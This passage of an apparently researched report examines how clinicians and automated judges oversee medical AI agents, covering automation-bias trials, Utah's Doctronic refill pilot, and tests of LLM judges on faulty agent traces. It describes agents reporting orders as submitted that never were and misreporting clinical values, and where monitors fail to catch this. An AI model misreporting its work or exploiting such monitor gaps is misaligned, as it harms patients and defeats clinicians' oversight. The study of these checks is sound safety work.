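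Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. In at least 484 of those, clinicians had followed the advice fully or partly, since they rejected it in only 232 cases overall.

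The clinicians had usually received good advice but did not make full use of it, which is a different failure from automation bias. They had committed to a plan before the alert appeared, which may have protected them from bad advice but made them slower to accept good advice. The trial had none of the extra incentives Penda had used earlier, so it may be a fairer guide to what a hospital would get by just switching such a tool on.

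Neither study shows how well clinicians would catch wrong orders from an agent. Unsafe alerts were rare, and the published adherence rates don't separate them from sound ones. In the trial, experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool, but treatment failures within two weeks did not measurably drop.

### Doctronic's renewals in Utah

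Utah's Doctronic pilot is closer to an agent's staged order, because a physician still decides on each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for common conditions.

The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and TechTarget reports that it referred the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations. When a physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. Physicians agreed with 69 percent of the referrals and called the rest overly cautious.

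At these rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician would approve about 655 and hold back 65. The second physician would renew about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither would approve on the information available. Of the 280 referrals, 87 would be unnecessary. The actual sample was small, so the true proportions could be quite different.

The second review could only raise the 97 percent figure, because the second physician examined only the cases that the first had held back. If second physicians had also examined some of the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned a few. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

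The physicians also judged each renewal only from the information the AI had gathered, which could omit a drug from another clinic if the patient forgot to mention it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares the benefits of that access with the information prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a drug. The comparison is reasonable, because a busy clinic may also renew a prescription without reading the chart. It would justify treating the pilot as no worse than usual care, but a physician who sees only the AI's interview still cannot find what the interview missed.

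The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect, and in April it called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. The department's argument depends on the approval step protecting patients, but the published results mainly compare the software with the physicians. They do not show how often the physicians approve a renewal they should have refused.

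The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly counts of accepted and denied requests, agreement rates for both, complaints, and any adverse outcome that Doctronic learns of, but a patient who has a bad reaction and goes to a hospital may never tell the company. After about three months, the office had received no report of a serious safety incident and had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

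### When agreement earns autonomy

Physician review of Doctronic's prescription renewals is due to loosen in stages. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that in the next phase a physician may check a renewal soon after the software issues it, and in the last phase physicians check only random samples. Sources differ on the size of each stage. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, says that physicians review the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the figure as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. For the second stage, Healthesystems says that every decision is reviewed for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports a sample of 10 percent.

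With 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug, so some drugs might reach the second stage without a single reviewed case. Counting patients by drug class would give much better coverage. If physicians found no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If they found none in 1,250 cases, the upper limit would be about 0.24 percent. A 10 percent sample of the second thousand would add only 100 cases to the first 250 and leave the limit near 0.9 percent.

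A staged scheme also assumes that agreement shows the software to be right. Legion Health's first threshold, for example, is agreement above 98 percent. If 5 percent of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and physicians catch 30 percent of those errors and never reject a correct recommendation, they will disagree with 1.5 percent of recommendations. Agreement will then be 98.5 percent, and on average the AI will pass. If the physicians caught 80 percent of the errors, agreement would be 96 percent and the same AI would fail.

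Inattentive reviewers thus help a faulty system qualify to operate independently, after which fewer of its decisions are reviewed. Doctronic's 91 percent would not have met Legion's standard, and neither would 97 percent. This shortfall is some evidence that Doctronic's physicians were not approving everything they were shown.

Penda's silent mode suggests a way to avoid the problem. If the software makes its recommendation without showing it to the physician, the physician cannot defer to it, so the physician's agreement is better evidence that the software is right. This works only while physicians still make every decision, so it has to come before the approval stage.

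### Saving attention for dangerous orders

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this evidence and argue that reviewers fail because hospitals ask them to approve too much. On this view, a hospital should let software handle low-risk actions, check a sample of them, and focus clinicians' attention on the orders that could do serious harm.

Some health systems already require human involvement for some tasks and not others. Lee Schwamm of Yale New Haven Health said in *Kill switches, guardrails* that his organization keeps a human in the loop for all clinical decision support, but lets administrative agents that exceed their benchmarks act alone, with periodic audits. Penda's colour-coded alerts apply a similar principle within clinical work, though its staff had to set the threshold for a red alert carefully. In early tests, the tool raised red alerts for details of the patient's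 history that clinicians there did not normally record, so Penda relaxed the rule to keep alerts from becoming a nuisance.

Reviewing only high-risk proposals can let fewer dangerous errors through, provided that clinicians pay closer attention when they have less to review. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 proposals are high-risk and contain 20 errors, while the other 800 contain 30. Clinicians who review everything and catch 30 percent of errors miss 14 of the high-risk ones. If they spend the same total time on only the 200, they have five times as long for each. If they then catch 70 percent, they miss only six high-risk errors. All 30 low-risk errors also get through, so the total rises slightly, from 35 to 36.

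The plan depends on sorting the orders correctly. An antibiotic for a urinary infection looks routine, so software working from the incomplete drug list for the woman on warfarin would have put her order in the low-risk group. But the sorting need not be perfect. In the same example, the hospital would be better off even if it wrongly placed 11 of the 20 dangerous errors in the group that nobody reviews.

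Penda's results give some idea of how well a language model sorts visits. Physicians found a treatment error in 68 percent of visits where the tool's last treatment rating was red and 34 percent where it was green. Errors were about twice as common in the red visits, but a clinician who looked only at those would have missed many errors. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of the apparent misses may have been matters of opinion.

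The plan also assumes that reviewers catch more errors when they have less to review, which the trials of AMIE, AI Consult and Doctronic did not test. A hospital could test this by planting known errors in a training copy of its record system and giving some clinicians the full queue and others only the high-risk orders. If the second group caught no more of the dangerous errors than the first, shortening the queue would save clinicians time but not make their approval safer.

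## Ways of helping the reviewer: sources, explanations, order of opinions and training

A hospital can also leave the queue as it is and give clinicians more help with each proposal. It can show them the agent's sources or reasoning, display how likely the answer is to be right, ask for their own opinion first, or train them to expect mistakes. Several of these aids have raised average accuracy in experiments, but fewer experiments have measured whether an aid stops clinicians from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

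### CORA and its citations

Chanda and colleagues built CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant) to answer dermatology questions and cite its sources. For their experiment, it searched guidelines and a textbook. If it judged the passages it found insufficient, it searched again with a new query, for up to three rounds. A language model then answered from the ten best passages and listed the ones it had used.

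In the experiment, published in August 2026, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. This produced 736 decisions, each with an answer before and after the advice.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, with 37 improving and one doing worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Judging from the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always following it, but they would have caught none of its mistakes.

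All 110 corrections came when CORA was right. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on a second look, so reconsidering alone probably helped little.

The adoption and resistance rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
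|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to take notice of supportive citations. When three physicians had rated a question and most of them found a supportive passage, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent for the other questions. But of the 17 right answers that physicians gave up after wrong advice, 15 involved a citation they considered supportive. (The other six harmful changes happened when CORA agreed with the physician's original answer, so wrong advice cannot explain them.)

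A passage can be relevant without proving the answer. For example, a guideline passage may recommend doxycycline for rosacea without mentioning that doctors normally avoid the drug during pregnancy. The passage would then seem to support giving doxycycline to a pregnant patient with rosacea.

The table's two columns compare different decisions, sorted by the physicians' own ratings. The researchers did not randomly decide which wrong answers came with supportive citations, so the experiment does not show that adding citations reduced resistance from 92 to 35 percent. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone the answer had already convinced may have read them more generously. An unsure physician may have been quicker both to see support and to switch. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, with or without a citation.

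To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to see the same wrong answer with a passage that seems to support it, one that is merely on the topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment. Their own study had no group without citations, and its resistance rates are based on only 48 decisions. The confidence intervals for the two rates (17 to 53 percent and 79 to 100 percent) do not overlap, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

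### Links to the patient's own notes

A chart summary can cite its sources by linking each sentence to the note it came from. These links make some errors much easier to catch. When Epic's tool described a severely narrowed heart valve as moderately narrowed, a link to the right line of the cardiology note would have let the physician find the mistake in seconds.

Sources and explanations may help reviewers only if they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link that opens a 12-page document at the top may leave the reviewer with too much searching to do.

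Links to sources don't help a reviewer find omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. A link can also lead to a source that is wrong. In the invented case of the man with a false penicillin allergy, a link from the summary would open a signed note that lists the allergy, making the reader more certain that the allergy is real.

CORA's results also suggest that a reader may open a note on the right subject and not notice that it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. But CORA cited medical literature, and a clinician may find it easier to check what a note records about one patient than whether a guideline settles a diagnosis.

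### Three kinds of explanation

Explanations are meant to let clinicians find any faulty step in the AI's reasoning. The visual explanations tested in Jabbour's study did not eliminate the harm from biased advice, but a language model can give its explanations in words.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

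| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with reasons | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, reasoned step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

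The ranges in the last two columns show separate results for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or a bare diagnosis, so only the comparison with the list of five supports this conclusion. Some of the advantage over the bare diagnosis came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, though they point out that this excluded the cases where the advice made the most difference.

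The radiologists also don't seem to have used the explanations to check the diagnoses. In the step-by-step group, they followed correct diagnoses 91 percent of the time when the explanation was correct and 94 percent of the time when it contained an error.

The results for the list of five suggest that showing doctors alternatives may not make them think more widely. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can look complete, so readers stop considering anything outside it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format. The radiologists also recorded no answer before seeing the advice, so a wrong diagnosis that matched GPT-4's could have been their own mistake, and the study does not show how often the advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

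A convincing explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. *AI Consilium* cites research in which models justified their answers step by step without mentioning something the answers depended on. It also cites a study in which explanations with significant errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

An agent's trace is better evidence than its explanation. In the warfarin case, the trace would have shown the doctor that the agent had not opened any letters.

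### Whether the AI or the physician goes first

If clinicians anchor on the AI's answer, a hospital could ask them for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4.

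In the AI-first group, physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, they answered using ordinary references, then gave the AI both the case and their answer. The AI returned its own analysis and compared it with the physicians' answer, which they then kept or revised. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The AI-first group averaged 85 percent and the AI-second group 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for the AI-second group's original answers. The 3-point gap was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which would most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

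This result is weaker evidence against asking the physician first than it seems, because the AI alone averaged 87 percent on these cases and anything that moved physicians closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong.

The results for the AI-second group give some idea of the harm. The score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12, or about 8 percent. Eleven of those 12 lost only one point out of four. The same count is impossible for the AI-first group because those physicians did not record their own answers before seeing the AI's opinion.

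In the AI-second order, the AI unexpectedly anchored on the physician's answer, even though it had been told to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time in the AI-second group, against 3 percent in the AI-first group, where it had not seen them. The AI could therefore repeat a physician's mistaken idea as a second opinion. Software could prevent this by storing the AI's analysis before sending it the physician's answer.

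### Committing to an answer

Asking for an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means deliberately interrupting people to make them think a decision through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

The evidence is mixed for cognitive forcing, which prompts reviewers to think through a case before accepting the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. The paper also cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias. They worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

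The physicians in the CORA study all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. In the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their answer 17 times. Committing first does not prevent these reversals, but it creates a record that a hospital could use to see how often they happen.

Asking clinicians why they changed their minds might help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed their mammogram ratings after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, their reasons split fairly evenly between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An interface could ask for the new evidence whenever someone reverses an answer, so that a doctor who has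 none would at least know she is relying on trust.

If doctors had to answer before seeing a staged order, they might have to write the whole order themselves, which would make the agent pointless. A shorter question might keep some of the benefit. For instance, before seeing the antibiotic, the doctor could be asked which of the patient's conditions or medicines limit the choice. A doctor who thought of atrial fibrillation might then ask about blood thinners. No trial described here has tested such a question.

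### Displayed confidence

A confidence rating is meant to show the reviewer what to check most carefully. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that language models cannot reliably detect when users should distrust their output, so a model's own rating may not help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used ratings from other models instead.

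Researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw two cues. The general cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The case-specific cue was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three models from different families. A control group saw only the cases and recommendations.

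Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, the gain in the other three would be about 15 points. This is the most direct evidence for any of these aids, because the researchers chose at random who saw the cues and knew which advice was wrong. But they report an overall score, not reversals, and they tested the two cues together. The traffic light may account for most of the gain, since a general accuracy figure is little help in judging advice about one patient.

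The light also has to be accurate. Three models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but miss one that ChatGPT makes on its own because they make the same mistake. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and physicians might treat it as CORA's users treated a supportive citation.

### Training and warnings

Training takes time once instead of at every order. But the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course and still scored worse with flawed advice. Everyone in Qazi's trial had AI training too, and the cues still improved their scores, so they had been making some avoidable errors despite the training.

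There is little evidence that general warnings help. Everett's team reminded physicians that the AI could be wrong and encouraged them to challenge it, but scores still fell in 12 cases. The trial had no comparison group that went without the reminder, so it cannot show whether the reminder prevented other drops in score.

Training might work better if clinicians learned which of their decisions were mistaken. CORA's physicians never found out whether its advice had been correct, so they could not learn which citations had misled them. A doctor on a ward is often in the same position, because the effects of a wrong order may appear days later under a colleague's care. Penda's individual coaching may have helped in this way, but its effect cannot be separated from the effects of Penda's other changes.

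### Planted test errors

A hospital could provide this feedback by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and later telling clinicians which of these they had signed. Clinicians who know that some orders are tests have a reason to keep checking even when the agent seldom makes mistakes. Support for this remedy comes mainly from reasoning rather than direct evidence, because Qazi's team planted errors to measure physicians' performance, not to improve it.

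The case for planting errors to measure how well reviewers catch them is stronger. If ten doctors each review ten planted errors and together catch 30 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between 21 and 40 percent. For one doctor who catches three out of ten, the range is 7 to 65 percent, so a hospital can use planted errors to assess a team long before it can use them to judge an individual fairly.

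The catch rate could also correct misleadingly high agreement figures. In the earlier example of a faulty system that passed Legion's threshold, physicians rejected 1.5 percent of proposals and caught 30 percent of errors. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the true error rate of 5 percent. This method assumes that physicians reject only wrong proposals and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Obvious planted errors, such as absurd doses, would make the reviewers look better than they are. A fair test would also include cases where the agent failed to prepare an order it should have.

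The software must cancel a planted order in a live record as soon as a clinician signs it, before it reaches the pharmacy, because a failure could harm a patient. A training copy of the record avoids this risk, but clinicians using it know they are being tested and may pay more attention than usual.

### What the help costs

An aid for the reviewer has no point if it takes more time than the agent saves, and that saving can be small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians spent 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that was not significant. In a later trial on treatment decisions, according to *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 did better but took longer.

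In Everett's trial, physicians also took longer per case when they answered before the AI, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI went first, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

The table adds invented figures to the earlier example of a doctor who reviews 60 staged orders a day at 20 seconds each. In this example, writing the orders herself would take her 90 seconds each, or 90 minutes a day.

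| Aid | Extra time | Total review time | Time saved compared with writing the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Opening one source link per order | 15 seconds each | 35 minutes | 55 minutes |
| A rating that marks six orders for closer review | 2 minutes for each of the six | 32 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Answering first on every order | 1 minute each | 80 minutes | 10 minutes |
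| Answering first on six chosen orders | 1 minute for each of the six | 26 minutes | 64 minutes |

Training and planted errors add little to these totals. Reviewing one planted order a day would take 20 seconds, and a 20-hour course spread over the first year's 240 working days would take five minutes a day.

On these assumptions, clinicians would have time for source links and ratings, but a hospital could ask them to answer first only on selected orders. Clinicians may also resist. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, users often found the most effective forms of forcing frustrating or cumbersome. A doctor who has to answer a question before each of 60 orders may soon type whatever gets her to the next screen, much as Penda's clinicians at first acknowledged red alerts without acting on them.

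## Automated checkers beside the human reviewer

Software can also check an agent's work, and it takes none of the clinician's time unless it raises a warning. A hospital could run such a checker on every staged order and alert the doctor to the ones that look wrong. How much this helps depends on which errors the checker catches, how doctors respond to its warnings, and how carefully they review orders when it gives no warning.

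A rule-based checker is a program that tests the agent's actions against fixed rules. For the potassium order, it could compare the patient's identifier in the order with the one in the task, look for a recent kidney test in the trace, and recalculate the dose. It applies its rules the same way every time but misses any mistake that no rule covers. MedGuard, for example, is a rule-based checker that searches for an existing order before it lets an agent send another.

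An LLM judge, like the one that grades much of PhysicianBench, receives the task and some or all of the trace. It can read free text and may notice errors that no rule covers. But it can assess only what it receives, so a judge given only the message "Potassium 3.1, order ready to sign" cannot tell whether the agent looked up the kidney test.

### 416 traces with one fault each

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026), Ghafouri tested both kinds of checker on deliberately damaged traces. The study used the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench and 15 new ones on replacing potassium or magnesium, and two open models attempted each task twice. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, then filled the gaps with scripted traces, for a total of 193 correct traces.

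Ghafouri then copied these traces and put a single fault into each copy, making 416 faulty traces with eight types of fault. For example, a copy might lack the laboratory lookup that should come before an order. Ghafouri made only harmless edits to another 60 copies, such as adding an extra zero at the end of a reported number, to check that judges were not just reacting to signs of editing.

Six open models served as judges: two sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of gpt-oss, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 trained for medicine. Each judge assessed every trace separately.

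A judge that flags everything catches every fault, so Ghafouri used a score that counts only the flags a fault itself causes:

score = share of faulty traces flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags 90 of 100 faulty traces and 60 of the 100 originals scores 0.30. A judge that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses scores zero on average.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated customer support desk. One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It could not detect four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, because it received the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. It still flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs with these faults, but that rate does not measure its ability to detect them.

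### What the judge has to read

Ghafouri varied how much of the trace the judges received. The table shows the judges' average results when instructed to examine each step.

| What the judge received | Score when the fault left the final answer unchanged | Score when the fault changed the final answer | Correct traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
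| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Automated judges shown only the final answer could not detect faults that left it unchanged. When the instructions asked for an overall verdict instead, the judges did no better and flagged 56 percent of correct traces. A hospital that tested such a judge only on faulty traces would conclude that it caught more than half of them.

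Showing the judge the record's responses reduced false alarms the most. Without them, a judge can tell that the agent requested a potassium result but not what the result was, so it can't check the agent's claims against it. With the full trace, the score across all faults was 0.75. Changing the instructions while keeping the evidence the same moved the score by at most 0.10.

Giving the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes a similar weakness in judges of agents that use websites, some of which accepted an agent's mistaken account of its work, such as a claim that it had applied a filter. A hospital may get better verdicts by giving the judge the record system's responses without the agent's reasoning.

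### Which faults each checker missed

The next table gives the share of faulty traces that each method flagged. The judges received the full trace.

| Fault | Traces | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as milligrams for milliequivalents | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
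| Order, or lack of one, that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory lookup missing | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rule-based checker had no rule about codes, so it missed every wrong code, while the judges caught nearly all of them. Together, the checker and a majority of the judges caught 97 percent of the faults. The dozen or so faults that both missed must all have been misreported values, because for every other type of fault, one of the two methods caught every case. The benchmark's grader caught 91 percent, but it accepted all 38 traces with a missing laboratory lookup. It also needs reference answers, which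 a hospital does not have for new patients.

The judges' difficulty catching misreported values is worrying because a clinician who reads only the agent's message is also poorly placed to catch them. The judges also did not always treat a discrepancy as an error. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine with explanations stating that the reported value contradicted the record.

Medical training did not help. MedGemma scored 0.73, while the general-purpose Gemma 3 scored 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and every other judge flagged all nine. Combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped.

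The 97 percent is probably too optimistic for a hospital. Ghafouri designed both the rules and the faults, and several rules closely match a type of fault. The correct traces had to pass the rule-based checker to enter the study, so its false alarm rate on them was zero by design. All the traces came from one simulated record system, and the tasks were short. On PhysicianBench's longer tasks, a judge would have far more to read. Each faulty trace had only one fault, and 32 of the 34 correct traces with medication orders were scripted. Ghafouri assigned the levels of potential harm by rule, without clinician review, and only 12 faults had the highest level.

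The rule-based checker also examined the agents' 1,260 original runs, which contained no planted faults. A quarter of them broke at least one rule, most often because of a missing laboratory check, an incorrect order, or an action that the agent reported but never submitted. Nearly all of these runs had also failed the benchmark. Only nine of the 587 runs that passed broke a rule, and in those nine the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. The benchmark therefore passed few runs with errors that the checker could detect. The more important result for a hospital is that the checker identified so many bad runs without using the reference answers.

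### Why most warnings may be false

About three in five traces in the experiment contained a fault, whereas most orders in a hospital should be correct. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's actions are faulty, and that a judge catches 85 percent of the faults and flags 3 percent of correct actions, as Gemma 3 did. Among 1,000 actions, the judge would flag an average of 8.5 of the 10 faulty ones and about 30 of the 990 correct ones, so about 22 percent of its warnings would be real.

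Using unrounded figures, Ghafouri calculates that 25 percent of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1 percent of actions were faulty, and 63 percent if 5 percent were faulty. Five false alarms among the 193 correct traces, a rate of 2.6 percent, would produce both results. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 percent. At a 1 percent fault rate, the share of real warnings could then be from about 13 to 44 percent.

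The same calculation for all six judges, from their rounded rates, shows how misleading a high detection rate can be.

| Judge | Faults caught | Correct traces flagged | Warnings per 1,000 actions | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 148 | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 58 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 137 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 38 | 22% |
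| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 38 | 21% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 17 | 42% |

A doctor who reviews 60 staged orders a day would get about two warnings a day from Gemma 3, with a real one about every two days. That is manageable, and the flagged orders would be far more likely to contain a fault than the rest. But she would learn that most warnings are false, as clinicians have learned from the drug alerts they routinely override. If she dismissed half of the real warnings along with the false ones, a judge that catches 85 percent of the errors would prevent only about 43 percent of them.

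False alarms make up a larger share of the judge's warnings as agents improve. If only one action in 1,000 is faulty and the judge stays the same, about 3 percent of its warnings are correct.

A warning that names the problem is quicker to check. A doctor can confirm "No kidney test before this potassium order" in seconds, but would have to go back through the whole trace to check a warning that says only "possible error". Ghafouri's judges reported the suspected step and the type of fault. A hospital should be more cautious about using a judge's stated confidence to rank its warnings. The judges were instructed to give the probability that an action was unsafe, but many gave high numbers to traces they had just called safe.

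### Information missing from a note

LLM judges are worse at detecting omissions in AI-written notes than other errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes about the same consultation. One note was complete, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. The judge received the transcript and one note at a time. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the faulty note lower, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5.

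Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on left-out information. The highest-scoring design flagged 8.3 percent of notes that lacked a fact and 6.5 percent of complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting software optimize the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine, whereas a false statement appears in the note. They got better results by first having a model list the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and grade their importance. A second step then checked the note for each fact separately, such as the patient's clindamycin allergy. If a critical fact was absent, the software flagged the note and named the fact.

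This method caught 24.6 percent of notes with missing information and flagged 2.7 percent of complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure caught 36.9 percent and flagged 6.2 percent, but it returned only a score. In 57 notes, the fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere. The first method caught none of these and the second caught four.

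With the same settings, the false alarm rates rose to 22.4 and 44.2 percent on real notes from three commercial AI note-takers. Some of those alarms may have been justified, because the notes that counted as clean could still have lacked something. After adjustment on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2 percent and flagged 5.2 percent of the notes that counted as clean. Any hospital would need to make a similar adjustment on its own notes. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and no independent clinicians have confirmed that a good note must contain the facts the team removed.

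The wording of a judge's instructions can also change how many errors it reports. In *One note in three*, a related study of the same note-takers, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) changed only the instructions for reviewing suspected errors, and the share that the reviewing models confirmed went from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. A vendor's claim that its checker found few errors therefore means little unless the vendor also discloses the checker's instructions.

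Judges did catch most of the missing laboratory lookups in Ghafouri's experiment. That was probably easier because MedAgentBench's instructions state what the agent must check before it orders a drug. A forgotten cardiology referral that nobody asked for would probably be harder to catch, like the allergy missing from the note. A summary of 200 notes would be even harder to check, since the software would first have to list every important fact in the chart.

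### When the checker finds nothing

The physicians in Biro's study missed omissions about as often as other errors, so they did not share the LLM judges' particular weakness in catching omissions. A clinician and a judge could complement each other, unless the clinician checks less because the judge has found no problem. No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians check less after an LLM judge approves an agent's order.

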